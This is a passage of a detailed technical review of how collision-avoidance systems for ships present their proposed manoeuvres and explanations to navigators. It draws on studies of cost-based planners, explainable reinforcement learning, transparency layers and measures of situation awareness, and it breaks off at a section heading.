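A band for measurement error does not cover a deliberate turn. If A turned 30° now, after 15 minutes it would be about 1.6 miles from its predicted position, far outside the band. But a band wide enough for every possible turn would cover too much of the chart to be useful. *Uncertainty-aware ship trajectory prediction via Spatio-Temporal Graph Transformer* uses machine learning on AIS data to predict ships' paths and the uncertainty in them, which it says earlier studies often neglected. This method could produce a narrower band where most ships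 follow the same route.

It is less certain that operators would read the band correctly. In *Effect of Visualization on Spatial Trajectory Prediction under Uncertainty*, Pugh, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested a shaded "cone of uncertainty" for paths such as a hurricane's, and noted that people are often overconfident about uncertain paths. A band with a hard edge could make this worse by suggesting that A cannot leave it, so shading that fades outwards seems safer.

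Ships can also reduce the uncertainty by sharing their routes. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, tested a display that showed the next seven waypoints of each nearby ship's route and, if the navigator wanted, the predicted point where two ships would meet. Twenty-four navigators in Sweden and Britain used it in simulated encounters between three ships.

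| Measure | Without shared routes | With shared routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance when taking action | 3.6 miles | 4.1 miles |
| Average passing distance afterwards | 0.9 miles | 1.1 miles |
| Breaches of the COLREGs | 2 | 11 |

The navigators acted earlier and passed farther apart, but broke the rules more often. Aylward and colleagues had too little data for statistical conclusions, and they counted a manoeuvre as a breach even if the ships had agreed on it by radio. The breaches are still worth taking seriously, because a navigator who can see another ship's plan may rely on it instead of the rules.

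Suppose A's shared route shows a turn to the north in five minutes. If A makes the turn, the two ships will run parallel and never come close, so the officer on own ship may decide to do nothing. But if A is late or has changed its plan without updating the route, the officer finds out only after it is too late to turn to 060°. The predicted meeting points have the same weakness, since they depend on both ships following their routes.

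Shared routes also clutter the chart. Even with only three ships, some navigators found it hard to tell which route belonged to which ship, because the routes overlapped and all had the same colour.

### When the route keeps changing

A collision avoidance system can recalculate its route every few seconds. If the operator does not follow AIM's suggestion, it keeps producing new ones, which may be quite different from the first.

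If a system always proposed the smallest safe turn to starboard in the worked encounter, its displayed route would shift from 050° at the start to 055° after two minutes, following the moving edge of the map's red sector. Each route would be correct when it appeared, but by the time an operator had spent two minutes checking 050°, it would no longer be safe. Turning to 050° at that point would take own ship within about 0.7 miles of B.

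Freezing the first route would hide this danger. A better display would propose a route with some margin and show how long it remains valid. With instant turns, 060° is safe for nearly four minutes, so the display could show a countdown beside it. AIM does part of this through its action time setting, which is the minimum delay before the suggested turn. With an action time of two minutes, the drawn turn starts two minutes ahead of the ship, so the operator has time to read the route before the ship reaches the turn.

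Sudden jumps in the proposed route are more confusing than a slow drift. Suppose the system gives each manoeuvre a penalty, with 10.0 for turning to 060° and 10.2 for slowing down. If noise in the radar data moves each penalty by 0.3, the proposal could switch back and forth. The separate limits that stop colours flickering work here too. The system keeps its current proposal unless that proposal becomes unsafe or another is better by a clear margin, such as 1.0.

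When the proposed route has to change, the old one could remain as a faint line for a few seconds, with a short note such as "A has altered course". The system should never replace a route at the moment the operator accepts it. It can keep the displayed route fixed while the operator reviews it, continue checking it in the background, and withdraw it with an alert if it becomes unsafe.

### When a bare route is enough

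A bare route on ECDIS is familiar to navigators, takes a second or two to find, and covers very little of the chart. If A were the only other ship, a line turning to starboard and passing astern of it would need little explanation, because the reason is already in the COLREGs. An operator with 60 seconds may be better off with that line than with dots, ghosts, bands and an animation.

More recent evidence on complicated traffic is mixed. Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students for *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. Participants rated an assistant's explanations about as highly in dense traffic as in a simple encounter, but they saw only still pictures, and the assistant was always right. In written comments, some questioned whether it could handle complex traffic in which one encounter leads to another.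 The four-waypoint route is a small example, since avoiding A brings own ship close to B.

The route alone is least helpful in this situation. As with the target colours, an operator who considers only A may think the system is overreacting and steer 030° instead, because the line to 060° doesn't show any connection to B.

Time marks alone would not prevent this. They would show that own ship passes A safely, and by such a wide margin that 060° might look even more excessive. The display also has to show that B affected the decision, the kind of information Madsen and colleagues added in a later, layered design. AIM draws a dashed line to the main target of each manoeuvre, but in this encounter that target would probably be A, which would reinforce the operator's mistake. A second dashed line, to B, would make the larger turn much easier to understand.

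## Explaining why a manoeuvre was chosen

A dashed line to B shows the operator that B affected the proposed turn, but not how. An operator who would have steered 030° still has to work out what is wrong with that course. A short explanation, such as "030° would pass 0.3 miles from B", can give the answer.

This is a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen manoeuvre (the fact) with a named alternative (the foil). Research in the social sciences suggests that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation can also be shorter, because it can leave out whatever the two manoeuvres have in common. The ship would pass safely astern of A on either 030° or 060°, so the explanation need not mention A.

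In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) developed a way to explain automatically why a manoeuvre was chosen, using costs that the collision avoidance system already calculates.

### How the planner chooses

*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, describes a planner that tests a fixed list of 52 simple manoeuvres. Each combines one of 13 course changes, from 90° to port to 90° to starboard in steps of 15°, with one of four engine settings: normal speed, slow ahead, stop or full astern. For each manoeuvre, the planner simulates own ship's movement, including the effects of wind and current, and extends the other ships' tracks in straight lines. It then gives every manoeuvre a penalty score, chooses the one with the lowest score, and repeats the process five seconds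 later with new data.

For one other ship at one future moment, the collision cost is

collision cost = K · |u − c|² · (1/t) · (R/d)⁴ if d ≤ R, and 0 otherwise

As before, u and c are the velocities of own ship and the target, d is the distance between them and R is the required passing distance. K is a weight and t is the time from now. Halving the distance multiplies the cost by 16, and an early danger raises it more than a late one. The squared relative speed represents the energy of a collision. Designers can change the powers of t and R/d, but 1 and 4 are typical.

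The total for a manoeuvre is

total cost = max(collision cost + rule penalty) + deviation cost + change cost

The maximum covers all ships and all moments, so only the worst combination of ship and moment counts. The rule penalty applies when a manoeuvre breaks the head-on or crossing rule. The deviation cost rises as own ship moves further from its planned course and speed, and the change cost penalises switching between manoeuvres. Both costs are higher for turns to port. The full version also has a penalty for running aground.

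The table applies this to the worked encounter, using invented weights. K is 1, with distances in miles, speeds in knots and times in minutes. The rule penalty is 100 and applies within 2 miles. A starboard turn of x degrees adds 0.01x² for deviation and 0.1x for change to the total, and a port turn adds three times as much. Slowing down adds at least 100, which rules it out here.

| Course at 12 knots | Collision cost | Rule penalty | Deviation and change | Total |
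|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000° (no change) | 867, from A | 100 | 0 | 967 |
| 345° | 0 | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| 030° | 857, from B | 0 | 12 | 869 |
| 045° | 30, from B | 0 | 25 | 55 |
| 060° | 0 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| 075° | 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 |

The planner chooses 060°. The port turn to 345° also clears both vessels by more than a mile, and the planner rejects it only because of the rule penalty.

### From costs to a sentence

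Jose and colleagues' version has seven costs: one for collision risk, two connected with the COLREGs, two for departing from the planned speed and course, and two for changing the previous speed and course. The explanation uses only the costs on which the chosen manoeuvre does better than the alternative:

F = {f : f(fact) < f(foil)}

From F, the software picks the cost for which f(foil) − f(fact) is largest. For 060° against 030°, it works like this:

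1. The collision cost is 0 for 060° and 857 for 030°, so it belongs in F. The deviation and change costs are higher for 060°, so they do not.
2. The collision cost is the only member of F, so it is also the largest gain.
3. A cost of 857 means nothing to a navigator, so the software replaces it with the passing distance.
4. A template turns the distances into a sentence: "060° passes B at 1.7 miles. 030° would pass B at 0.3 miles."

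Among the other costs, a rule penalty is shown as the number of the relevant rule, and a deviation as a change of course or speed. The explanation therefore depends on which alternative the chosen manoeuvre is compared with.

| Alternative to 060° | Where 060° costs less | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 000°, the original route | Collision by 867, rules by 100 | 060° passes A at 2.7 miles instead of 0.35 |
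| 030° | Collision by 857 | 060° passes B at 1.7 miles instead of 0.3 |
| 345° | Rules by 100 | 345° conflicts with Rule 15 |

An operator who saw only the first row would still think, wrongly, that 060° is far too large a turn for A. The comparison with 030° corrects this. The choice of alternative therefore matters a great deal, and Jose and colleagues always show two comparisons, one with the original route and one with another manoeuvre.

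To find the second alternative, the software takes a characteristic, such as "port turn", "reduced speed" or "closer to original route", and selects the best-scoring manoeuvre that has it. In the worked encounter, the best-scoring manoeuvre closer to the original route is 045°, not 030°. The explanation would then be that 045° passes B at 0.7 miles. An operator considering 030° would still learn that B is the reason, but not how close 030° comes to it.

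The software also cannot explain why it did not choose a course that the planner never tested. A turn to 050° clears both vessels, and by the table's formula its cost would be only 30. If the operator asked why the system chose 060° instead, none of the costs would be lower for 060°. The system did not choose 050° because the planner tests courses at 15° intervals and 050° is not one of them. Jose and colleagues avoid this problem by taking alternatives only from the planner's own list, but a display that accepted any course would need a message for untested ones.

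The weights also affect which reason the operator reads. If a designer raised the rule penalty from 100 to 1,000, the planner would still choose 060°, but the comparison with the original route would show Rule 15 as the reason instead of the distance from A. Johansen and colleagues call the choice of these settings critically important and say it involves economic, ethical and legal questions as well as technical ones.

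Jose and colleagues' software prepares the explanation before the ship turns. It simulates the encounter in five-second steps, running the planner at each step, and generates the explanation for the first step at which the planner departs from the planned course or speed.

### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues showed their explanations to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, senior deck officer certificates. The display drew the proposed manoeuvre in white, the alternative in orange and the original route in faint red, with dots spaced according to speed. The course and speed of each option, the two explanations and a table of target data appeared beside the map.

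Each officer watched four videos of encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions, and accepted or declined the system's proposal after each one. All four officers accepted it in both single-ship encounters, one head-on and one crossing. In the third encounter, two ships approached head-on, and three officers declined. In the fourth, own ship had to give way to one crossing ship and was the stand-on vessel for another, and three officers accepted.

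The three officers who declined the proposal in the third encounter wanted to contact the other vessels and make a different manoeuvre that broke a COLREG. This does not mean that the explanation failed, because an officer can understand why the software proposed a manoeuvre and still want to arrange something else by radio, which this planner cannot do. The officer who decided in favour of the proposal by comparing it with the alternative found that comparison particularly valuable in this encounter.

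The officers also answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10. They rated the explanations favourably for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was sufficient for the decision, perhaps partly because the display lacked the usual radar plotting tools and a camera picture.

The officers' answers about reacting quickly suggested some added workload, though the study did not measure workload directly. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the drawn route was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. This fits the earlier experiment, in which students could usually understand a route shown without an explanation when one ship was involved, but misread one when there were two.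 The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest showing them on request.

Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. They suggested options with different passing distances and times. One officer thought speed reductions were rarely worth showing because ships seldom slow down to avoid each other.

These comments are useful to designers, but the study provides little evidence that the explanations improve decisions. Nobody saw the same encounters without explanations. The officers could pause and rewind the video, so they could read for as long as they liked. The simulated vessel was an agile eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots, whereas the operator of a loaded cargo ship has fewer chances to correct a bad choice. One officer thought explanations would be more valuable on a large, slow ship for that reason. Jose and colleagues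 also warn that some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty.

The most important limitation is that the system had perfect data about the other vessels. Without a track for B, the planner would choose 030°, at a cost of 12, and the explanation would be that this course passes A at 1.2 miles instead of 0.35. If the operator asked about 060°, the answer would be that 030° stays closer to the planned course. Both explanations would be true, but neither would alert the operator to B.

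### When the explanation is easy to understand

In their survey for *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation, showing participants the assistant's decision with importance scores for speed and rudder. Participants found the output easy to understand, rating it about 4 out of 5 on average, but seldom changed their own decision after seeing it. Most had already reached the same answer, so they had little reason to change.

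The researchers prepared the explanations by hand to match the correct decision, without running a real system. This is a reasonable way to study attitudes, but it means that people can find an explanation clear even when no computer reasoned that way. An explanation of a real system's decision could be clear but wrong about the system's reasons, and participants' ratings would not reveal the error.

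Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the system reached its decision. An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none. If the display names A as the only reason for a turn when the software was responding to B, the operator may overrule the turn for what seems a good reason.

### Danger and attention in a learned system

Faithfulness is harder to establish for a system that learned to steer by trial and error. Yoshioka and Hashimoto built such a system in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (2024; journal version 2025). They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the most reward. Their display is meant to show which ships the system rates as dangerous and which ship it is trying to avoid.

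The system loses points when another ship is inside a set area around own ship, and loses more if that ship is getting closer to the centre. For the simulated ship, which is 340 metres long, the area extends about 2.2 kilometres ahead, 1.1 kilometres to starboard, and half a kilometre to port and astern. The system gains points for heading towards its next waypoint, but gets no separate reward for obeying the COLREGs.

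The system has two neural networks. The actor sets the rudder every five seconds. The critic estimates the Q-value of an action, which is the total reward the system can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. An ordinary critic produces one number for the whole situation. Yoshioka and Hashimoto built theirs to produce one for the waypoint and one for each ship:

Q = Q(waypoint) + Q(ship 1) + Q(ship 2) + …

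A low Q-value for a ship means the critic predicts penalties from that ship, so the display can use the value as a danger score. Comparing the Q-values for the chosen rudder setting and for steering straight ahead also suggests why own ship is turning. In one simulated encounter, own ship turned right after ten minutes and the values for avoiding collisions improved. Two and a half minutes later it turned left to head for the waypoint, although this was slightly more dangerous.

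The danger scores may rise late for a large ship. In the published settings, a reward loses 2% of its weight with each five-second step, so a penalty 21 minutes away has less than 1% of its full weight. The scores would therefore show almost no danger from A at the start of the worked encounter, when the officer has under four minutes to choose 060°.

Attention comes from the actor. The actor first turns the data on each ship into a list of numbers, called features. A further network compares each ship with the others and gives it a score, z. A formula called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

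attention for ship i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The actor uses these weights to average the ships' features before it sets the rudder, so a ship with a higher weight influences the average more. Because the weights must add up to 1, some ship always gets attention, even when none is dangerous. In one test, an overtaking ship received almost all the attention after own ship had avoided every collision.

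Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiply each ship's attention by its danger score and call the result intention. In an invented version of the worked encounter, A and B each have an attention of 0.5, but A's danger score is 0.9 and B's is 0.1. Their intentions are then 0.45 and 0.05, so the display would make B look almost irrelevant to the larger turn.

Yoshioka's poster *説明可能な避航操船AIの開発* gives a later formula, which replaces the danger score with the difference between the Q-value of the chosen action and the lowest Q-value available for that ship. This measures how much the action helps with each ship. In an example from Osaka Metropolitan University's *船同士の衝突を回避する自動運転システムを開発* (2025), the system classes two ships ahead as dangerous, one crossing from the right and one oncoming, and the display gives avoiding the crossing ship as the main reason for the turn. That is more informative than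 two equally red targets. But the formula might not help with B, because a starboard turn initially points own ship towards B, which probably gives B a low score.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto tested the system only in simulations, with up to six other ships. In the encounters they show, it kept other ships out of the protected area. They also compared their two measures of intention, one based on the change in Q-values and the other on attention and danger. Both measures rose similarly at about ten minutes, but their trends differed for much of the time before that. Nobody can tell which measure was right without an independent test of what caused the turn.

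The title of Osaka Metropolitan University's *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025) goes well beyond this evidence. Hashimoto says more cautiously that the work may earn the trust of maritime workers. No mariners had evaluated the displayed intentions, and the poster lists such an evaluation as future work.

### Do attention weights show the cause of a decision?

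Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's predictions, mostly using networks that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often had no correlation with other measures of which words mattered. They also found that very different weights could lead to the same prediction.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how researchers produced those alternative weights. They either shuffled the original weights or searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. In one example, a network had to answer where John had travelled. The researchers moved its attention to a word unrelated to the question, and the output hardly changed. If a designer could swap the attention on A and B without affecting the rudder, those weights would explain the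 turn poorly.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith removed words from the calculation by setting the words' attention weights to zero. They found that the word with the highest weight usually mattered more than a word with a lower one, but removing it often had little effect on the decision. They often had to remove so many words to change the decision that the list of removed words was useless as an explanation. Someone could also deliberately conceal which words a network relies on. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) mentions experiments in which researchers trained a network to keep its attention away from certain words while remaining just as accurate.

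Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in "Attention is not not Explanation". According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the artificial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the existence of alternative weights does not prove that the learned ones are meaningless. In another test, described in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they gave the learned weights to a simpler network. It did significantly better than the same kind of network without them, so the weights must have contained useful information. On some datasets, though, a network with equal attention on every word did about as well as one with learned weights, so attention was not needed there.

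Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against using attention as an explanation is incorrect. They isolate the part of attention that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and show that it has a causal role in language tasks that depend on context. This is a good defence of efficient attention, but it does not justify reading raw attention weights as reasons.

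There are also arguments for and against using attention weights to explain the ship system's decisions. Its actor encodes each ship separately before applying attention, and Serrano and Smith found attention more helpful when a network had not already mixed information between its inputs. However, a large weight on a ship has little effect if the ship's features are close to zero. The attention score for ship A also depends on data about ship B, so B can influence the turn by changing A's weight. The danger scores come from the critic, while the actor sets the rudder. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly, but the actor can still choose a different action from the one the critic scores highest.

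A direct test would be to remove B from the data and run the simulated turn again. If own ship then steers 030°, B caused the larger turn. If the turn stays the same, a display that highlights B is misleading. Yoshioka and Hashimoto's network accepts any number of ships, so the test would be easy to run, but they do not report running it.

### Approximating a network with a tree

Another approach is to keep the network unchanged and build a simpler model that imitates it. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, tried this on a network that had learned to dock a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network took nine inputs, such as speed and distance to the berth, and set the force and angle of the thrusters.

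A linear model tree sorts each situation through a series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether the nearest obstacle is less than 20 metres away. Each path ends in a leaf with its own linear formula:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + constant

The tree runs beside the network, and the formula in the current leaf gives each input a share of the credit or blame:

importance of input i = wᵢxᵢ / (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + …)

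Suppose the formula for a thruster adds 10 for the distance to the berth and subtracts 12 for speed. The explanation then gives distance +45% and speed −55%. The formula's constant term is left out, so a leaf whose formula is only a constant produces no explanation.

The first tree had 681 leaves, and its outputs differed from the network's by an average of about 8% to 9% of the full range. When it steered the vessel alone, it failed to dock about 3% more often than the network. The two differed most when the network failed. Gjærum and colleagues therefore suggest that a large difference might trigger an alarm, which would be useful even if the explanations were imperfect.

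*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) improved the method by making the tree consider position first, then obstacles, then speed. A tree with 312 leaves now had average errors of only about 1% to 2%. The researchers also designed one display for developers, with graphs of every input, and another for operators under time pressure, with the inputs combined into four groups, namely distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading. A high importance for speed means that speed affected the action, but an operator could easily think it means that the vessel is going fast. The researchers did not test either display on users.

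The method works with almost any network, and the tree is fast enough to run in real time. It is also simple to measure how closely the tree's outputs match the network's. But the tree can match those outputs for different reasons. As own ship approaches A, the distance and the TCPA fall together, so the tree might use the distance where the network uses the TCPA. Both would output the same turn, but the displayed reason would be wrong.

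The importance figures also leave out the questions that led to the leaf. If the tree changes its formula because an obstacle is within 20 metres, the obstacle may be the main reason for the action and still get a low importance figure. The operator cannot read the whole tree either, because it has hundreds of leaves. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge these problems and point out that the explanations would be guaranteed correct only if the tree replaced the network, but the network docked better in their tests.

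### Checking the explanation

Explanations that come directly from a cost function are easier to verify. Jose and colleagues also generate their explanations after the planner has decided, but from the same costs that determined the decision. To check whether B caused the larger turn, an engineer can remove B's collision cost and run the planner again. With the weights in the table, the choice changes from 060° to 030°. The operator can check the passing distances independently with the radar's trial manoeuvre function.

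This confirms that the explanation matches the calculation, but not that the designer chose sensible weights or that the system has detected every ship.

There is still a reasonable case for learned systems. Yoshioka and Hashimoto argue that nobody has found a set of rules that works in every encounter, since even experts disagree about congested traffic. Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would benefit from more candidate manoeuvres when there are many ships, but allowing one change of manoeuvre along the way raises the number of candidates from 52 to 2,704. A learned system may find a smoother route through such traffic.

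A designer could pair a learned system that proposes a course with separate software that calculates the passing distances and rule conflicts for that course and for the operator's preferred alternative. If the network proposed 060°, the display could show that this course would pass B at 1.7 miles, while 030° would pass B at 0.3 miles. This would justify the manoeuvre but not explain how the network chose it. An officer with four minutes to accept or reject a turn would probably find the justification more useful than the explanation.

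## How much of the machine's reasoning to show

A screen could show everything described so far at once: a marker on every target, risk colours, a ring of unsafe courses, the route with its time marks, and a sentence explaining why 060° is better than 030°. An officer with under four minutes to accept or reject the turn could not study all of it, and the marks might cover the faint echo of a small boat. The designer therefore has to choose which parts of the system's reasoning to show first and which to hide until the operator wants them.

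Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the classification society DNV, worked on this problem with several colleagues for a doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. They divided the information into transparency layers, drew them on a radar screen and tested them with navigators.

### Sorting the information

The work began with a goal-directed task analysis, which breaks the goals of a job into the decisions a person has to make and lists the information each decision needs. Van de Merwe and colleagues observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work. In the worked encounter, one goal is to pass A safely, and one decision is whether own ship must give way. To decide, a navigator needs to know A's bearing, heading and vessel type. Someone supervising an automatic system needs the same facts, but also how the system has interpreted them, such as whether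 it too has classed A as crossing from starboard.

The resulting list does not specify how much to display, or when. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) expected that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor, while isolated items would not give the full picture. They sorted the list with a four-stage model of information processing (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which engineers can use to decide which parts of a job to automate. Van de Merwe's slide presentation *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023) uses the model to decide what the system should disclose to its supervisor.

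The graphical techniques in earlier sections fit the four stages fairly well.

| Stage | In the worked encounter | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detecting and tracking A and B | Bounding boxes, target markers |
| Information analysis | Predicting passing distances, classing A as a crossing vessel | Risk colours, maps of unsafe courses |
| Decision selection | Choosing 060° | A drawn route |
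| Action implementation | Sending orders to the autopilot and engine | Heading and speed readings |

The software works down this table, but the display starts at decision selection and works back up. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. If the answer looks odd, the supervisor can check the analysis behind it, and then the inputs to that analysis. The last stage has no layer of its own because the system only carries out the decision there.

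### Three radar pictures

The first mock-up shows only the decision. Own ship is at the centre of a radar screen, meeting another ship head-on. A line shows own ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps, and the label "GW" means it intends to give way. A panel on the left gives the current and next actions, including speed. The supervisor can tell from this that own ship is about to turn 12° to starboard. Van de Merwe and colleagues proposed this as the minimum a supervisor needs.

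The second mock-up adds the analysis. The ship on a collision course is red because its predicted CPA is below the minimum. Another ship is orange because the system took it into account when planning the manoeuvre. Codes beside them give the type of encounter and vessel, such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. An indicator around own ship marks where it can manoeuvre within one six-minute step. Tables list further target data and the factors the system considered when calculating a safe speed.

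The third mock-up adds the inputs. Every target now has a green circle and an initial classification by ship type and encounter type, and the tables include sensor status.

In the worked encounter, B should be shown as an orange target because orange marks its influence on the turn, which danger colours alone leave out. Some operators would probably read orange as a milder red and think that B is already a threat. That mistake does little harm here, since it would also lead them to avoid 030°.

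The manoeuvrability indicator is less helpful. After six minutes on 030°, own ship would still be 2.7 miles from B, so an indicator that covered only the next six minutes could mark that course as open. The planned track also covers too little time. Its three steps span 18 minutes, but on the full route own ship turns back north after 20 minutes and passes closest to B after 26.

The order of the layers matters most if the system has no track for B.

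| Layers on screen | B tracked | B not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Track to 060°, "GW" | Track to 030°, "GW" |
| Decision and analysis | A red, B orange | A red, B uncoloured |
| Decision, analysis and inputs | B also has a green circle | Every target except B has a green circle |

In the first two layers, an untracked B looks the same as a tracked ship that did not affect the decision. Only the third layer shows the difference, and an operator convinced by the first two has no reason to open it. Working backwards from the decision is a natural way to check a system's judgement, but it leaves the evidence of a missed boat until last. A designer could always show a thin green circle on every tracked target and leave the classifications and sensor tables for the third layer. The circles would add some clutter, but much less than the full display.

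### Testing the layers on 34 navigators

To test the layers, the researchers needed encounters varied enough that participants would not recognise them. A navigator with five years' experience built 70 in a desktop simulator, including crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters and some with no risk of collision. Two other navigators spent a day and a half checking them. They judged the type of encounter and which vessel should give way, and rated how realistic, complex and likely each was.

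In the more complex encounters, something limited own ship's choice of manoeuvre. In one crossing, for example, own ship had to give way while a buoy restricted its turn, much as B does. The researchers left out bad weather, technical failures and conflicts with two ships at once, so these encounters were not designed to test whether a supervisor notices a ship that the system has missed.

Two more navigators then thought aloud as they looked at five encounters with the layers switched on. The researchers asked them to predict how the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. In one crossing, the system changed only its speed.

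*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

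| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness overall | Better | Worse |
| Level 2 (understanding) | Better, and enough to cancel the effect of complex traffic | Worse without that help |
| Mental workload | No increase | Higher |
| Time to understand the decision and planned actions | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Longer |

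The level 2 result is the most encouraging. In the worked encounter, an operator has to understand that B limits the turn, and extra ships normally make that kind of understanding harder. The layers helped most where participants in the earlier experiment with bare routes were most confused.

The finding of no difference in workload is also fairly convincing, because the questionnaire was sensitive enough to detect the effect of complex traffic. Officers who tried Jose and colleagues' contrastive explanations hinted at some added workload, though nobody measured it.

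Operators take longer to understand a display that shows the machine's reasoning. If reading the reasoning took another 20 seconds (an invented figure), an operator would have room for it in the two and a half minutes that own ship realistically has for the turn to 060°, but an operator with only 60 seconds would lose a third of the available time. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical uses. The thesis summary mentions effects on awareness and "task performance", but this doesn't necessarily mean that both improved, since slower comprehension is also an effect on task performance.

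A military experiment found no such delay. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested people who managed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent. Transparency improved their performance without increasing workload or response time. One possible reason for the difference is that a comparison of two plans saves the operator some arithmetic, whereas a navigator who sees "GW" and a 12° turn may feel finished until the reasoning gives them something else to check. If so, some of the extra time goes to useful checking.

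### Measuring situation awareness

"Better situation awareness" can mean quite different things, depending on how researchers measure it. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they pause a simulation, hide the screens and ask questions, then compare the answers with what was really happening. For the worked encounter, the questions might be:

- Level 1: where are the vessels within five miles?
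- Level 2: which vessel makes 030° a poor choice?
- Level 3: how close would own ship pass to B on 030°?

SAGAT is well suited to a ship simulator. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, used it several times during simulated voyages of a coastal trading vessel in the Baltic. SAGAT's main weakness for testing transparency is that the display may contain the answers. An operator who has read "GW" can say that own ship gives way without having judged the encounter. This still counts as awareness, but it is only as accurate as the system's classification.

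The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate their own experience. In its short form, the score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation needs, and supply is how much attention the person can give. Suppose two operators rate each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Operator | Understanding | Demand | Supply | SART score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
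| Has not noticed B | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Has noticed B and knows why 030° is dangerous | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The operator who missed B gets the higher score because the encounter seemed easy. SAGAT would rank the two operators correctly, but only if it included a question about B.

At least one experiment's result depended on how situation awareness was measured. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, including one in which participants planned missions for a helicopter and drones. Transparency improved awareness when it was measured with SAGAT but not with SART. The reviewers suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

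Workload scores need similarly careful interpretation. The NASA Task Load Index, the most common workload questionnaire, combines ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and other factors. In one reviewed experiment, people supervising a robot reported more workload when it gave them more information, but the increase came mainly from higher physical demand ratings. The researchers attributed this to the extra reading.

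Ratings of the explanations themselves are harder still to interpret. The survey in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* used eight statements about qualities such as whether the assistant was clear, distracting or useful. Statistical analysis showed that the statements measured three separate things, so averaging all eight would not mean much.

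### Operators preferred to see what happens next

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested a different set of layers, made up of labels, diagrams and simulations. Nautical students and licensed navigators used them in a ship simulator, and the researchers measured their awareness with SAGAT and asked how satisfied they were. Van de Merwe was a co-author, so the differences between the two experiments do not reflect rival schools of thought.

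Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness, projecting what will happen. This fits the earlier experiment, in which all seven students asked for a way to fast-forward the encounter. But the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

These findings may be connected. Projection is hard mental work, and a simulation does it for the operator, which is a good reason to like it but also leaves the operator with less to do. If B is tracked, an operator who plays the encounter forward on 060° sees own ship clear both vessels and can reasonably accept the turn. If B is not tracked, the same function shows own ship on 030°, passing 1.2 miles from A through apparently empty water. An operator working out the future positions by hand would have to look at the radar picture and might notice B's echo.

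Some seafarers expect this problem. One respondent in the survey mentioned above worried that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and others feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. The survey did not measure whether these things happen, and people in a simulator session may also wait to see what the machine does. Still, the tendency Madsen and colleagues observed makes the fears harder to dismiss. Whether passive operators accept wrong advice is a separate question, which can only be tested in experiments where some of the advice is wrong.

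A designer could keep the operator more active by starting the simulation only after the operator has chosen a course to compare with the system's. This takes longer than watching one proposal, and nobody seems to have tested whether it prevents passivity.

### What 17 earlier experiments found

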